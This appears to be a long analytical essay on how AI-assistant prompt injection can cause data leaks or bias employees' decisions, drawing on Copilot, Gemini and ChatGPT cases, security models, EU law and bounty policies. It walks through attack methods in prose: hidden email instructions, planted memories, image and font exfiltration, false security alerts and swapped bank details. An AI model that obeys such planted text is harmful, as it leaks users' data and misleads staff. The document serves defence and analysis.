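Most of these participants were judging products or public issues for a small payment. Employees differ from them in ways that could weaken or strengthen an assistant's influence. A procurement manager usually knows more about suppliers than a member of the public knows about fluoridation, and Xu and colleagues found that benefit summaries had less effect on people who knew the subject. Colleagues may also challenge the manager's conclusion, and the original documents are available. But the manager may use the same assistant every day, on the employer's recommendation, and have little time to check its answers.

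Expertise did not fully protect BCG's consultants from accepting bad answers in an earlier field experiment with GPT-4, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published formally in 2026. McGlauflin (2023) reports that consultants did worse on a business problem when they used GPT-4, and worse still if they had received 30 minutes of training in its use and limitations. The training had made them overconfident. BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, adds that GPT-4's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when a task does not suit it. Harvard Business School also links the study to the danger of trusting polished output too much. The experiment is the strongest evidence that professionals can accept bad answers from an assistant, but it concerns mistakes more than deliberate slant.

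Staff also have to consider how they look to their employer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 workers hired through the freelance site Upwork to categorise images. An HR specialist helped decide which 30 per cent would receive another job offer, and the researcher varied whether the specialist could see how often workers changed their answers to match the AI's. The paper treats workers' concern about their image as a barrier to using AI. It might protect them from bad advice, but it could also make them reject good advice or hide that they had taken it.

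Counting changed answers is a better guide to workplace decisions than a survey of attitudes. For numerical forecasts, researchers often calculate the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If a manager first expects sales of 100, the assistant predicts 140, and the manager settles on 110, the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. This weight measures how far the advice moved the manager, but not whether it should have. To detect influence risk, an experimenter would also have to vary what shapes the advice, for example by planting a preference in some assistants, then tell the managers about it and see whether they changed their forecasts back.

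Selective summaries and slanted suggestions would probably sway staff in the same direction as the people in these experiments, since the effect appeared across quite different topics. The size of the effect on staff is much less certain, because none of the experiments followed employees for months as they used their own company's assistant on decisions with lasting consequences.

Even a small effect could matter when a decision is close. Suppose a slanted summary shifts staff opinion by a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the search experiment, and opinions follow a bell curve. If half the staff favoured Firm A before, about 60 per cent would favour it afterwards. If only 2.3 per cent had favoured it, the share would rise to just 4 per cent. A planted recommendation would therefore most help a supplier that was already a serious candidate, and the company would find it hardest to notice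 that anything had gone wrong in such a case.

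## How a data leak differs from influence on beliefs

A stranger's email could cost one company its merger price and lead another to choose the wrong hosting firm. The two companies would investigate in different ways, for these reasons:

1. A leak is an event in which confidential data crosses a boundary and reaches someone who is not entitled to it.
2. Influence is a difference between what someone believes and what that person would otherwise have believed.
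3. Records can show that an event happened. They cannot show what someone would otherwise have believed, so an investigator has to estimate that from a comparison, such as an experiment.
4. A remedy has to act where the harm lies, which is at the boundary for a leak and in the belief or decision for influence.

If all four are true, leaks and influence need different evidence and different remedies.

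The second statement can be written as

Δ = B₁ − B₀

Here B₁ is how strongly a manager favours Firm A after reading the assistant's answer, and B₀ is how strongly the same manager would have favoured it if nobody had planted a sentence in the assistant's memory. An investigator can ask the manager about B₁ but can never observe B₀. Influence risk covers only changes the manager would reject after learning the cause, so the investigator has to work out both what B₀ would have been and whether the manager would reject the change.

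### Leaks that leave no trace

Some leaks are as hard for a company to see as a change in what an employee believes. In ReLeak's code attack and in ShadowLeak, the outgoing request started on the vendor's servers, so the employer had no traffic to inspect. But the request left a particular machine at a particular time. The vendor may have logged it, and the outsider's server received it, so a record somewhere could show whether data leaked, whereas no log contains B₀.

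Bob's email to Alice is a harder case, because all that crossed the boundary was a date that Bob knew how to read. If Bob had thought that any whole number of millions from 1 to 31 was equally likely, the date removed

log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits

of uncertainty. Information theorists often measure leaks this way, as a change in what the outsider can infer. On that view a leak is itself a change of belief, and the contrast between an event and a belief looks less sharp.

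Still, the leak gives Bob a true belief that he had no right to, while the influence gives the manager a belief that may be true or false but rests on a cause the manager would reject.

Identifying a leak can involve judgement and what-if questions too. A log may record that an employee opened an overshared personnel file, but not whether the company would have wanted that. Data also counts as exfiltrated through an assistant only if it would not have reached the recipient otherwise. This is usually easy to establish when the recipient is an outsider's server with no other access to the mailbox. It is much harder to establish that a manager would have chosen Firm B without the assistant.

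### Influence that someone can delete

A planted memory entry looks like a counterexample to the claim about influence, because the employee can find it and delete it. A security team can also look for the people who clicked the link that planted it, but Microsoft's published sample searches cover one week, or 30 days at most. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, the finance chief clicked the button "weeks earlier", so these searches could miss the click.

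Finding the entry proves that somebody planted it, just as finding the email in an EchoLeak attack would. It does not prove that the entry changed anything. The company could test this by asking the assistant the same question many times, with and without the entry. Suppose that the assistant recommends Firm A in 80 of 100 runs with the entry and 50 of 100 without it. If the entry never turns the assistant against Firm A, the share of the 80 recommendations that depended on it is

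(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%

The entry has clearly biased the assistant, yet in any single case the assistant would probably have recommended Firm A anyway. The assumption can also fail, because blunt orders sometimes backfire. The test measures only the assistant's answers, and the manager may have settled on Firm A before asking.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Doing so might expose the entry, but the assistant might instead defend the recommendation with more statistics, as GPT-4 did with the consultants.

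Deleting the entry protects later answers, but it does not change the opinion the manager has already formed or cancel a contract the company has signed.

### One planted text, two kinds of harm

An outsider could send an email instructing the assistant to put the merger price in an image address, or to describe Firm A favourably. The two attacks are the same until the model reads the email, so a filter that catches the email prevents both. Leaks and influence therefore don't need entirely separate defences.

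After the model has read the text, data leaks and influence on beliefs require different defences. An allowlist for images can stop the price from leaking but has no effect on a slanted paragraph. A manager who reads the original bids can correct that paragraph, although a price that has already leaked cannot be recovered.

A filter on incoming mail addresses only part of a company's influence risk, even if it handles every outsider's email, because it does nothing about influence from the vendor, the employer or the model's own habits.

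### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists made a similar distinction in the 1970s, when the US military wanted computers that could hold information at several levels of secrecy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed a model for confidentiality, and Kenneth Biba designed one for integrity. In both models, every subject (a person or program that acts) and every object (such as a file or message) has a level.

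In the Bell-LaPadula model, c is the level of confidentiality. A subject s and an object o have to satisfy two rules:

s may read o only if c(s) ≥ c(o)

s may write to o only if c(s) ≤ c(o)

The reading rule stops a clerk from opening secret files, and the writing rule stops a general, or a program working for the general, from copying a secret into a file the clerk can open.

In Biba's strict model, i is the level of integrity, or how far the company can trust something. The inequalities point the other way:

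s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)

s may write to o only if i(s) ≥ i(o)

A trusted program may not take in unreliable data, and an untrusted one may not alter reliable data.

Suppose that the assistant, the staff and the company's own files have level 2 on both scales, and that outsiders, their emails and their servers have level 1. The rules then give these results:

| What the assistant does | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
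|---|---|---|
| Reads an outsider's email | Allowed (2 ≥ 1) | Forbidden (2 > 1) |
| Reads the merger file | Allowed (2 ≥ 2) | Allowed (2 ≤ 2) |
| Sends the merger price to an outside server | Forbidden (2 > 1) | Allowed (2 ≥ 1) |

Bell-LaPadula forbids the last step of a leak, while Biba forbids the first step of an attack by planted text. A system that enforced only Biba's rules could therefore send the merger price to anyone, and a system that enforced only Bell-LaPadula's rules could let a stranger's email change the company's sales figures.

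Both models need exceptions to work in an office. Bell-LaPadula would have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had applied the writing rule to image requests, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a supplier a delivery date. The model therefore allows "trusted subjects" to break the writing rule. Alice has that role when she approves the reply to Bob, which lets the revenue figure leave the company.

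Biba's strict rule would keep the assistant from reading any outside mail. Biba also described a milder version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a subject may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted thing it has read:

new i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)) = min(2, 1) = 1

David C advises lowering a model's privileges when it reads someone's text. By the same principle, an assistant could summarise a stranger's email but could not save anything to its memory or change a company record.

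The policy works less well for the manager who reads the summary. If the manager also dropped to level 1, they could not approve a contract after reading a single outside email. A company could not work that way and has little reason to, because people can read an unreliable source and discount it. Biba's rules treat any contact with untrusted text as contamination, but whether the text influences a reader depends on how the reader judges it.

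### A true but slanted summary

Suppose the company has twelve accurate internal documents about the two hosting firms, six favouring each. The assistant's summary covers five that favour Firm A and one that favours Firm B. Every document has level 2, the manager may read all of them, and nothing leaves the company. The summary could easily change the manager's mind, but it breaks neither Bell-LaPadula's rules nor Biba's.

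If an engineer gave the assistant level 1 because any language model can select badly, every summary would also have level 1, and the label could not distinguish a slanted summary from a fair one. Labels record where text came from, not what the assistant left out, which is the source of the slant in this case.

Detecting a slanted summary requires a standard for a fair one. Counting documents would catch the five-to-one imbalance, but a count can mislead. If one document says that Firm A is close to bankruptcy, a summary that gives both firms equal space would be bad. Deciding how much each fact matters takes knowledge of hosting contracts, which neither security model includes.

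### The two risks side by side

| | Data leak | Influence on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of flow | From the company's data to someone not entitled to it | From the assistant, or someone who shaped its answer, to staff |
| Detection | Logs, if the company or vendor kept the right ones | Comparison with answers or decisions made without the influence |
| Attribution | The destination may identify the thief, but a relay can hide it | A planted text may name the firm it favours; a model's habits have no single author |
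| Reversibility | A company can change a stolen password but cannot recall a price | Staff can reconsider until they act; after that, it depends on the decision |
| Who is harmed | The company and anyone the data describes | The company, its staff and suppliers it wrongly rejects |
| Who can fix it | Mostly the vendor; the company can limit access and outbound channels | The vendor, the employer and staff who check the sources |

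Influence can be easier to attribute than a leak. A data thief has no reason to leave a name, but a planted recommendation has to name the firm it promotes, which is how Microsoft could count 31 companies. The name still doesn't prove that the firm was responsible, because a competitor might have planted the recommendation hoping it would backfire.

The party with the strongest complaint may have no access to the evidence. Firm B could lose the contract because of a planted sentence, but it has never dealt with the customer's assistant and cannot inspect its memory. People whose data leaks often can't see the evidence either, but the law may require somebody to tell them about the leak.

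### Breach notification under the GDPR

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the GDPR's definition of a breach covers security failures that lead to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a company to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company must record every breach, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A vendor that processes data for a company must alert the company to a breach without undue delay, which matters for leaks that only the vendor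 can see.

These duties start when somebody notices the breach, so the 72-hour period does not begin while a leak is undetected. A flaw that nobody has used is not a breach and does not trigger the duties.

The 72-hour notification rule may soon change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus notification on higher-risk incidents. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that national governments had agreed their position but the Parliament had not, so the 72-hour rule remained in force.

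The GDPR may not cover some leaks, but it might cover some attempts to influence staff. It may not apply to a stolen merger price, because a price is not personal data, although contracts or stock-market rules may impose other duties. If an outsider plants an entry in the assistant's memory saying that a named manager prefers Firm A, the outsider has arguably altered personal data, so the GDPR might apply. The risk to the manager's rights would usually be small, so the company might only have to document the incident.

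The required notification is also based on the assumption that a company can assess the harm. The company has to describe the breach and its likely consequences and, where possible, estimate how many people and records it affected. An investigator with good logs can provide these details for a stolen mailbox. For a slanted summary, the investigator could count the readers but not the opinions it changed.

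### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing influence because it bans some manipulative uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's aim as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

The ban is narrow because several conditions must all hold. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, someone must market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

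The European Commission's *Recital 29* reproduces the Act's explanation of the ban on harmful manipulation. The harm can be financial and can build up over time, and it counts even if the provider or employer did not intend it. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so the ban does not cover Firm A's brochure.

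Firm A's planted sentence is more doubtful. It is deceptive, and a bad contract could do serious financial harm. But Firm A neither sells nor runs the assistant, and it is unclear whether planting a sentence in someone else's assistant counts as using an AI system. The recital also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from factors outside the system that the provider or the company deploying it could not control or reasonably have foreseen. Vendors will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen planted sentences now that Microsoft has publicly described the practice.

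In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects, for example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people to take proportionate measures before putting it on the market. These could include technical safeguards, user controls and clear instructions. The Commission also expects companies that deploy a system not to bypass its safeguards.

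An employer that secretly told its assistant to play down the drawbacks of a reorganisation would fit the ban better than Firm A does, because the employer controls the system and chose the technique. Staff would still have to show significant harm. The recital also mentions the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, but those rules protect consumers, and a manager buying hosting for a company is not acting as a consumer.

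Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the ban can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but hidden influence is difficult to suspect. The ban itself does not require an employer to report suspected manipulation within 72 hours or to tell the staff who read the answers.

### What vendors accept as a security flaw

Vendors pay outside researchers who report flaws, and the rules of these programmes show what the vendors treat as a security problem. Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click, the rating is "important". These are guidelines, and Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though it needed a click.

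The same table has an entry for injections that let an attacker "influence or manipulate the generated output", but gives it no severity rating. Microsoft assesses content problems separately and decides only whether each is in scope for investigation. Its information integrity category covers false, misleading or incomplete material that someone created to deceive or manipulate public understanding. A biased recommendation to one finance chief fits this category poorly because the public never sees it. The missing severity rating does not mean that Microsoft rates such influence as low.

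The difference between a data leak and influence on beliefs affects what researchers can earn for reporting flaws. For an event in February and March 2026, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but only if it rated them critical or important. Standard awards went up to $8,000 for both information disclosure and "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. An injection that only biased an answer had no severity rating, so it could not qualify. The rules also excluded content that appears "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive", which researchers could report under the heading "AI derived harm". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer product, has a similar exclusion.

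An early 2025 version of Google's general bug bounty rules covered faults that substantially affect "the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Google's separate programme for AI products has eight categories. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the most serious covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". According to SecurityWeek, the top reward for such an attack on a flagship product is $20,000, compared with $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

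Google therefore pays more for some attacks on integrity than for leaks. These programmes distinguish between a demonstrable change to an account and a change in what an answer says. A planted memory entry involves both. Writing the entry modifies the victim's account, and might earn a reward if Google accepted that a promotional sentence has a clear security impact. The biased recommendation that appears three weeks later counts only as a change in what an answer says.

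Other vendors draw a similar line. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no channel for reports, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed particular AI flaws, the study counted how many accepted each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
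|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers, and harmful output includes much that is unrelated to influence at work, such as offensive text. The vendors' reasons for excluding problems are more informative. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said researchers could not reproduce the result. Amazon's policy describes some issues as having "no clear application security impact". A biased answer is open to all of these objections, because it may appear in one conversation and not the next, and it looks like an assistant's ordinary work.

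Programmes have good reason to exclude such reports. One that paid for every questionable answer would receive more reports than anyone could investigate, and engineers could not fix most of the problems with a patch. But Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI vendors, and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws. The incident database defines harm broadly and relies partly on journalists, so it does not measure which problem is worse, but the comparison suggests that security programmes receive few of the complaints that the public hears about.

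### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classes reports about AI as either incidents or hazards. Both SearchLeak and recommendation poisoning are classed as incidents, which might suggest that the OECD considers both harms equally real.

The AI-generated explanations give little support for that reading. According to the OECD entry on SearchLeak, the repair came after attackers had exploited the flaw, which "confirms the harm was realized", but Microsoft's own record contradicts this. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* infers harm because Microsoft had tracked real attempts. It also gives the number of companies as more than 50, apparently confusing Microsoft's count of prompts (50) with its count of companies (31).

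Neither case has a known victim, so "hazard" would be the better label for both. The OECD states that the monitor's text does not represent its official views, so the matching labels are weak evidence of how seriously governments take either problem.

The entries also differ on who is affected. The SearchLeak entry lists businesses and workers, while the recommendation poisoning entry lists businesses and consumers. The second list leaves out employees who rely on a poisoned assistant at work.

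### Does "softer" mean less serious?

Influence is softer than a leak in the sense that it works through someone's judgement and leaves less definite evidence. Many people would also conclude that it does less damage. A rough calculation can test this, since the expected loss in either case is

expected loss = change in probability × cost of the worse outcome

Suppose that a company is bidding for work that would bring a profit of $4 million, and has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The assistant leaks the bid, a rival undercuts it, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. The expected loss is

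0.30 × $4 million = $1.2 million

Now suppose that the company is choosing a hosting firm for five years. Firm A would charge $50 million and Firm B $45 million for the same service. A slanted summary raises the chance of choosing Firm A from 50 to 60 per cent, roughly the shift that the search experiment would imply for an evenly divided group. The expected loss is

0.10 × $5 million = $0.5 million

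The leak costs more than twice as much in this example, but that result depends on invented prices and on the assumption that the assistant has a modest effect. If the assistant persuaded as strongly as the chatbot that sold sponsored e-books, the chance would rise by about 39 percentage points and the loss would be about $1.9 million. Nobody knows whether a chatbot could have that effect on a hosting contract.

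A security team still has reasons to treat leaks as more urgent and to repair a zero-click leak first. A thief can take data without anyone's agreement, but a planted recommendation works only if a manager accepts it, and often a finance department and a lawyer as well. The company can also reverse its choice at any time before it signs. A leaked bid is clearly a harm, whereas a change of opinion may be an improvement, and investigating every persuasive answer would leave the team no time for other work.

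The opposing argument is that these checks may be weaker than they look. If the manager, the finance department and the lawyer all read summaries from the same assistant, their three approvals may protect the company no better than one. A company can change its price if it discovers before the deadline that its bid has leaked, but it may repeat a biased decision if it never discovers the bias. Five hosting decisions with an expected loss of $0.5 million each would have a total expected loss of $2.5 million. A slant in a widely used model could also push many companies towards the same supplier, and each would see only its own choice, which would look reasonable.

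The difficulty of proving influence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. A company can estimate that harm by looking at the size of the decision and the number of people who rely on the assistant's account of it. For a $50 million contract, having one person read both bids before anyone sees the summary would cost little.

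## Cases that involve both a leak and influence

The leaked bid and the overpriced hosting contract were separate losses, but a single attack can involve both a leak and influence. It can use a false belief to obtain data, or use stolen data to create a false belief. An employee who reads a false security warning and types a password into a fake login page has been influenced and has leaked the password. Such cases test whether a leak, which is an event, can be told apart from influence, which is a difference between what someone believes and what they would otherwise have believed.

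### False security warnings

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI products. An outsider sends an employee an email containing invisible instructions. When the employee asks Gemini for a summary, Gemini adds a warning, apparently from Google, that the employee's password is no longer safe, and gives a phone number to call. An employee who calls it reaches the attacker, who can ask for the password.

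Gemini never has the password, so limiting its access and outbound channels would not prevent the leak. The employee takes the password across the boundary because they are mistaken about who wrote the warning. This still counts as data exfiltration through the assistant, because Gemini's summary was one of the causes. It is also influence, because the employee would reject the warning if they learned where it came from.

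Google responded by updating its models to recognise such instructions and blocking phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links does not stop an attack that gives the victim a phone number instead. Figueroa suggests removing invisible text before the model reads the email, and checking summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. 0DIN rated the risk moderate because the victim has to act, and TechBriefly (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of real attacks.

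*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, moved the attack from email to web pages. The researchers added instructions to a page, opened it in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary, followed by a link and a false notice that a new device had joined the user's account. Another version showed a QR code instead. Scanning it opens the fake site on the victim's phone, bypassing the link previews and password manager on their computer that might have exposed it.

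ChatGPhish also leaked data before the reader could believe the false notice. ChatGPT's page loaded the attacker's image automatically, and the request revealed the reader's IP address and browser type, and the time of the answer. Blocking outside images would stop that leak and the QR code, but the false notice and its link would remain. OpenAI could not reproduce the problem in Permiso's first report and eventually marked a revised version as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline lists no fix before publication.

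In March 2026, Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined the two harms more closely. A planted email made Copilot add a false security alert to its summary, search for recent Teams messages, and put material from them into the alert's link. An employee who clicked the link to secure their account could send internal data to the attacker without typing anything. Permiso cautions that link checking or other controls might have stopped the request.

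The result depended on where the employee used Copilot. Outlook's summary button sometimes refused to summarise the email, and the Copilot pane in Outlook was usually cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to follow the instructions. Few employees would know about these differences. Microsoft reproduced the problem five days after Permiso reported it and finished fixing it on 11 March.

The flaw's severity score gives far more weight to the leak than to the false alert. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists a score of 7.1, based on a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity:

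4.22 + 2.84 = 7.06, rounded up to 7.1

If the flaw had caused only the low loss of integrity, the score would have been

1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25, rounded up to 4.3

An alert that obtained an administrator's password could do more damage than a few leaked Teams messages. But a scorer who counts only the flaw's direct effects would leave out a password that the employee gives away afterwards.

#### Do people notice?

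Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reports that Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the Copilot flaw, was most struck by how much more convincing the alert became inside the assistant. His impression is plausible, but Permiso tested Copilot's behaviour and did not measure how employees reacted.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 participants did realistic tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate, while the researchers tampered with what the agent read, remembered or did. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly, although 75.3 per cent had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. In some scenarios, technical experts were easier to deceive than other people because they trusted the agent's process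 and paid less attention to its content.

Li and colleagues argue that people judge whether an unexpected email is safe, but mainly check whether a task they have given an agent is finished. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The better warnings interrupted the work and made the agent's claim easy to check. To test Ahmeti's observation directly, researchers could show some people a false alert in an email and others the same alert in a summary.

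### Chatbots that ask for personal information

A chatbot can also obtain data by asking for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined four sets of instructions with three language models. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. The researchers could confirm 40 cases of false data because some participants had already given their true details to the recruitment site.

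| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | 3 |
| Asked directly | Most | 16 |
| Gave help, then asked | Most | 17 |
| Offered sympathy and shared stories | In between | 4 |

More than 90 per cent of people who used one of the three data-seeking chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24 per cent of people who saw a voluntary form. The chatbots had an advantage in this comparison because they could keep asking throughout a conversation. Most of the data was fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country.

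The direct chatbot obtained more data than the sympathetic one, but it also made people suspicious. Some said they felt interrogated, and many gave it false details. People trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one. Giving a false name keeps the real one from leaking, so people's beliefs about the chatbot partly determined whether it obtained anything confidential.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tried to obtain particular kinds of information. Their 84 participants in China asked chatbots for help with study, work and everyday life. Each chatbot secretly tried to learn something, and some used manipulative strategies, such as making a false claim about the user and waiting for a correction. The chatbots obtained the information they were after in 61.7 per cent of dialogues with these strategies and 20.2 per cent without them, a ratio of

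61.7 / 20.2 ≈ 3.1

The paper uses a higher baseline, 32.7 per cent, when it compares the strategies one by one. The most successful strategy, which adapted to the user, worked 73.3 per cent of the time, only 2.2 times that baseline. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, and the experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that some were probably false.

The chatbots obtained more of the targeted information during work tasks than during everyday tasks, perhaps because questions about money or achievements seem natural in a conversation about work. However, participants disclosed their own details, and an employee might guard a merger price more carefully than a personal detail such as a hobby.

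In both experiments, the people who had set up the chatbot received everything the user typed, as would a dishonest vendor or employer. An outsider who planted a question in Copilot's context would still need an outbound channel to collect the answer, so closing those channels would protect against the outsider but not against the vendor or employer. An employee who never types a password into a chat is protected against all of them.

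### Planted memories

An outsider can also plant an instruction in an assistant's memory and wait for the data to arrive. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a data leak and a change to memory as separate demonstrations, although CoSnitch is often described as combining them in this way. Both demonstrations targeted Copilot Personal, which Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, identifies as the free consumer version. Neither involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product.

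In the leak, the victim clicked a link that made Copilot run the outsider's request. Copilot read an email from the victim's connected Gmail account and opened a web address containing data from that email. The attack did not require changing Copilot's memory.

The memory attack began when the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, which Copilot saved as a lasting memory. In one example, altered memory led Copilot to describe a known software flaw as harmless. Varonis says a planted memory could also contain an instruction to forward data, but does not demonstrate this. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing them on 18 August 2026.

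Johann Rehberger had already used memory to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. When a user asked Copilot to summarise it and then answered a harmless question about the summary, Copilot saved a hidden instruction to memory. If the user later typed a password into a new chat, Copilot created a page that requested a font from Rehberger's server, with the password in the address. The browser's rules were less strict about fonts than about images.

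This attack did not require anyone to form a false belief. The outsider altered stored data, which is a breach of integrity, and the altered data then caused a breach of confidentiality. A planted memory becomes an influence risk only when it changes what someone thinks. A promotional entry might do this, and a planted memory could also do it if an administrator believed Copilot's claim about the software flaw. If the administrator then left the flaw unrepaired and criminals used it to steal files, the influence would have led to a leak that did not pass through Copilot.

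Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route in March 2026. Closing the font route would have stopped the leak even if Copilot had kept the planted memory. Rehberger also recommends that an assistant suggest a memory and wait for approval unless the user clearly asked it to remember something. In the Einstein attack, Copilot saved the memory silently. In another of Rehberger's demonstrations, a small "Memory updated" note below the user's message indicated that Copilot had saved something.

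### A supplier's bank details

Influence can cost a company money without any confidential data leaving it. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed this with Copilot at the 2024 Black Hat conference. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* describes their session. An outsider's email changed the bank details that Copilot gave an employee for a payment. Futurism reports that the employee did not have to open the email.

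Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* adds that Copilot still cited the original files. The genuine citation made the false answer look as if it came from a reliable file. An employee who opened the file would have found the right account number, but one who saw only the link would have had more reason to trust the wrong number. In ConfusedPilot, the attacker instead hid the false document by suppressing its citation.

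If an employee believes the answer, they send the company's money to the attacker. An image allowlist or a ban on outgoing messages would not prevent this, because the payment goes through the bank. The company could instead protect itself, whatever the employee believes, by paying suppliers only at accounts already in its records and confirming any change by calling a number it has used before.

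The influence is also unusually easy to prove in this case. An employee who asked Copilot for a supplier's account number would almost certainly have paid the right account if Copilot had given the correct number, whereas nobody can observe what a manager would have thought of Firm A without a slanted summary. Influence is therefore not always harder to prove than a leak, and it is easiest to prove when the question has one correct answer that the company has on record.

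### A stolen calendar and a convincing message

A leak can also lead to influence. Suppose an outsider uses a flaw like the one Miggo found in Gemini to copy a finance manager's calendar, which shows a meeting with a colleague named Priya about the office lease. The next day, the manager receives an email that appears to come from Priya. It mentions the meeting and asks the manager to approve the revised lease through a link.

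In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details help by asking 180 US workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the recipient's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project, much like the details in the stolen calendar.

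Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 per cent. Across all three steps, the odds rose by a factor of

1.28³ ≈ 2.1

If 20 per cent of people would open the least detailed email, about 34 per cent would open the most detailed one. But participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and only said what they would do, so these figures do not predict behaviour in a real inbox.

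Wrong or vague details made the emails less convincing. A stolen calendar would help an outsider avoid such mistakes, but outsiders can often find useful details without stealing anything. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied AI-written emails based on public social media posts. Across 35 emails, more personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (−1 would mean that a more personalised email always seemed less suspicious, and 0 would mean no such pattern). A stolen calendar therefore matters most for details that are not public, such as who attended yesterday's meeting.

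ChatGPhish included a small documented leak of the reader's IP address and the time of the answer, which could help with a later deception. Permiso says these details could confirm that a particular person had read a page, which it calls useful "pre-targeting" for another attack. Permiso did not carry out that second attack.

Better protection of the assistant could have prevented the calendar theft, but it cannot stop the email that follows, because the outsider can write it without the assistant. The manager has to check with Priya through another channel. If the manager deletes the email, the attempt at influence has failed, but the outsider still has the calendar.

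### Whether mixed cases defeat the distinction

The distinction between a leak and influence holds in mixed cases as long as the two can be separated in principle. They are hardest to separate in the Copilot alert, where a false belief leads the employee to click and the same click sends the data out. Even there, either could happen without the other. The employee would still believe the alert if the browser blocked the request and no data left. If Copilot put the same data into an image that loaded automatically, the data would leave even if the employee ignored the alert.

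For a stolen password, the steps can be written as

P(theft) = P(warning appears) × P(employee believes it) × P(password gets out)

where each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose that these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The chance of theft is then 9 per cent. A password manager that the employee relies on, and that fills in passwords only on the genuine site, might reduce the last figure to 0.1 and the chance of theft to 1 per cent. The employee would be just as likely to believe the warning, and might still call a phone number in it.

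These attacks therefore combine two harms, and the distinction between leaks and influence is more useful for classifying the steps of an attack than the whole attack. The distinction is less clear when the question is whether the assistant caused the leak. A log can show that an employee entered a password on a fake site, but not whether the employee would have believed the same warning in an ordinary email. As with a planted memory entry, only comparing the two could give an estimate.

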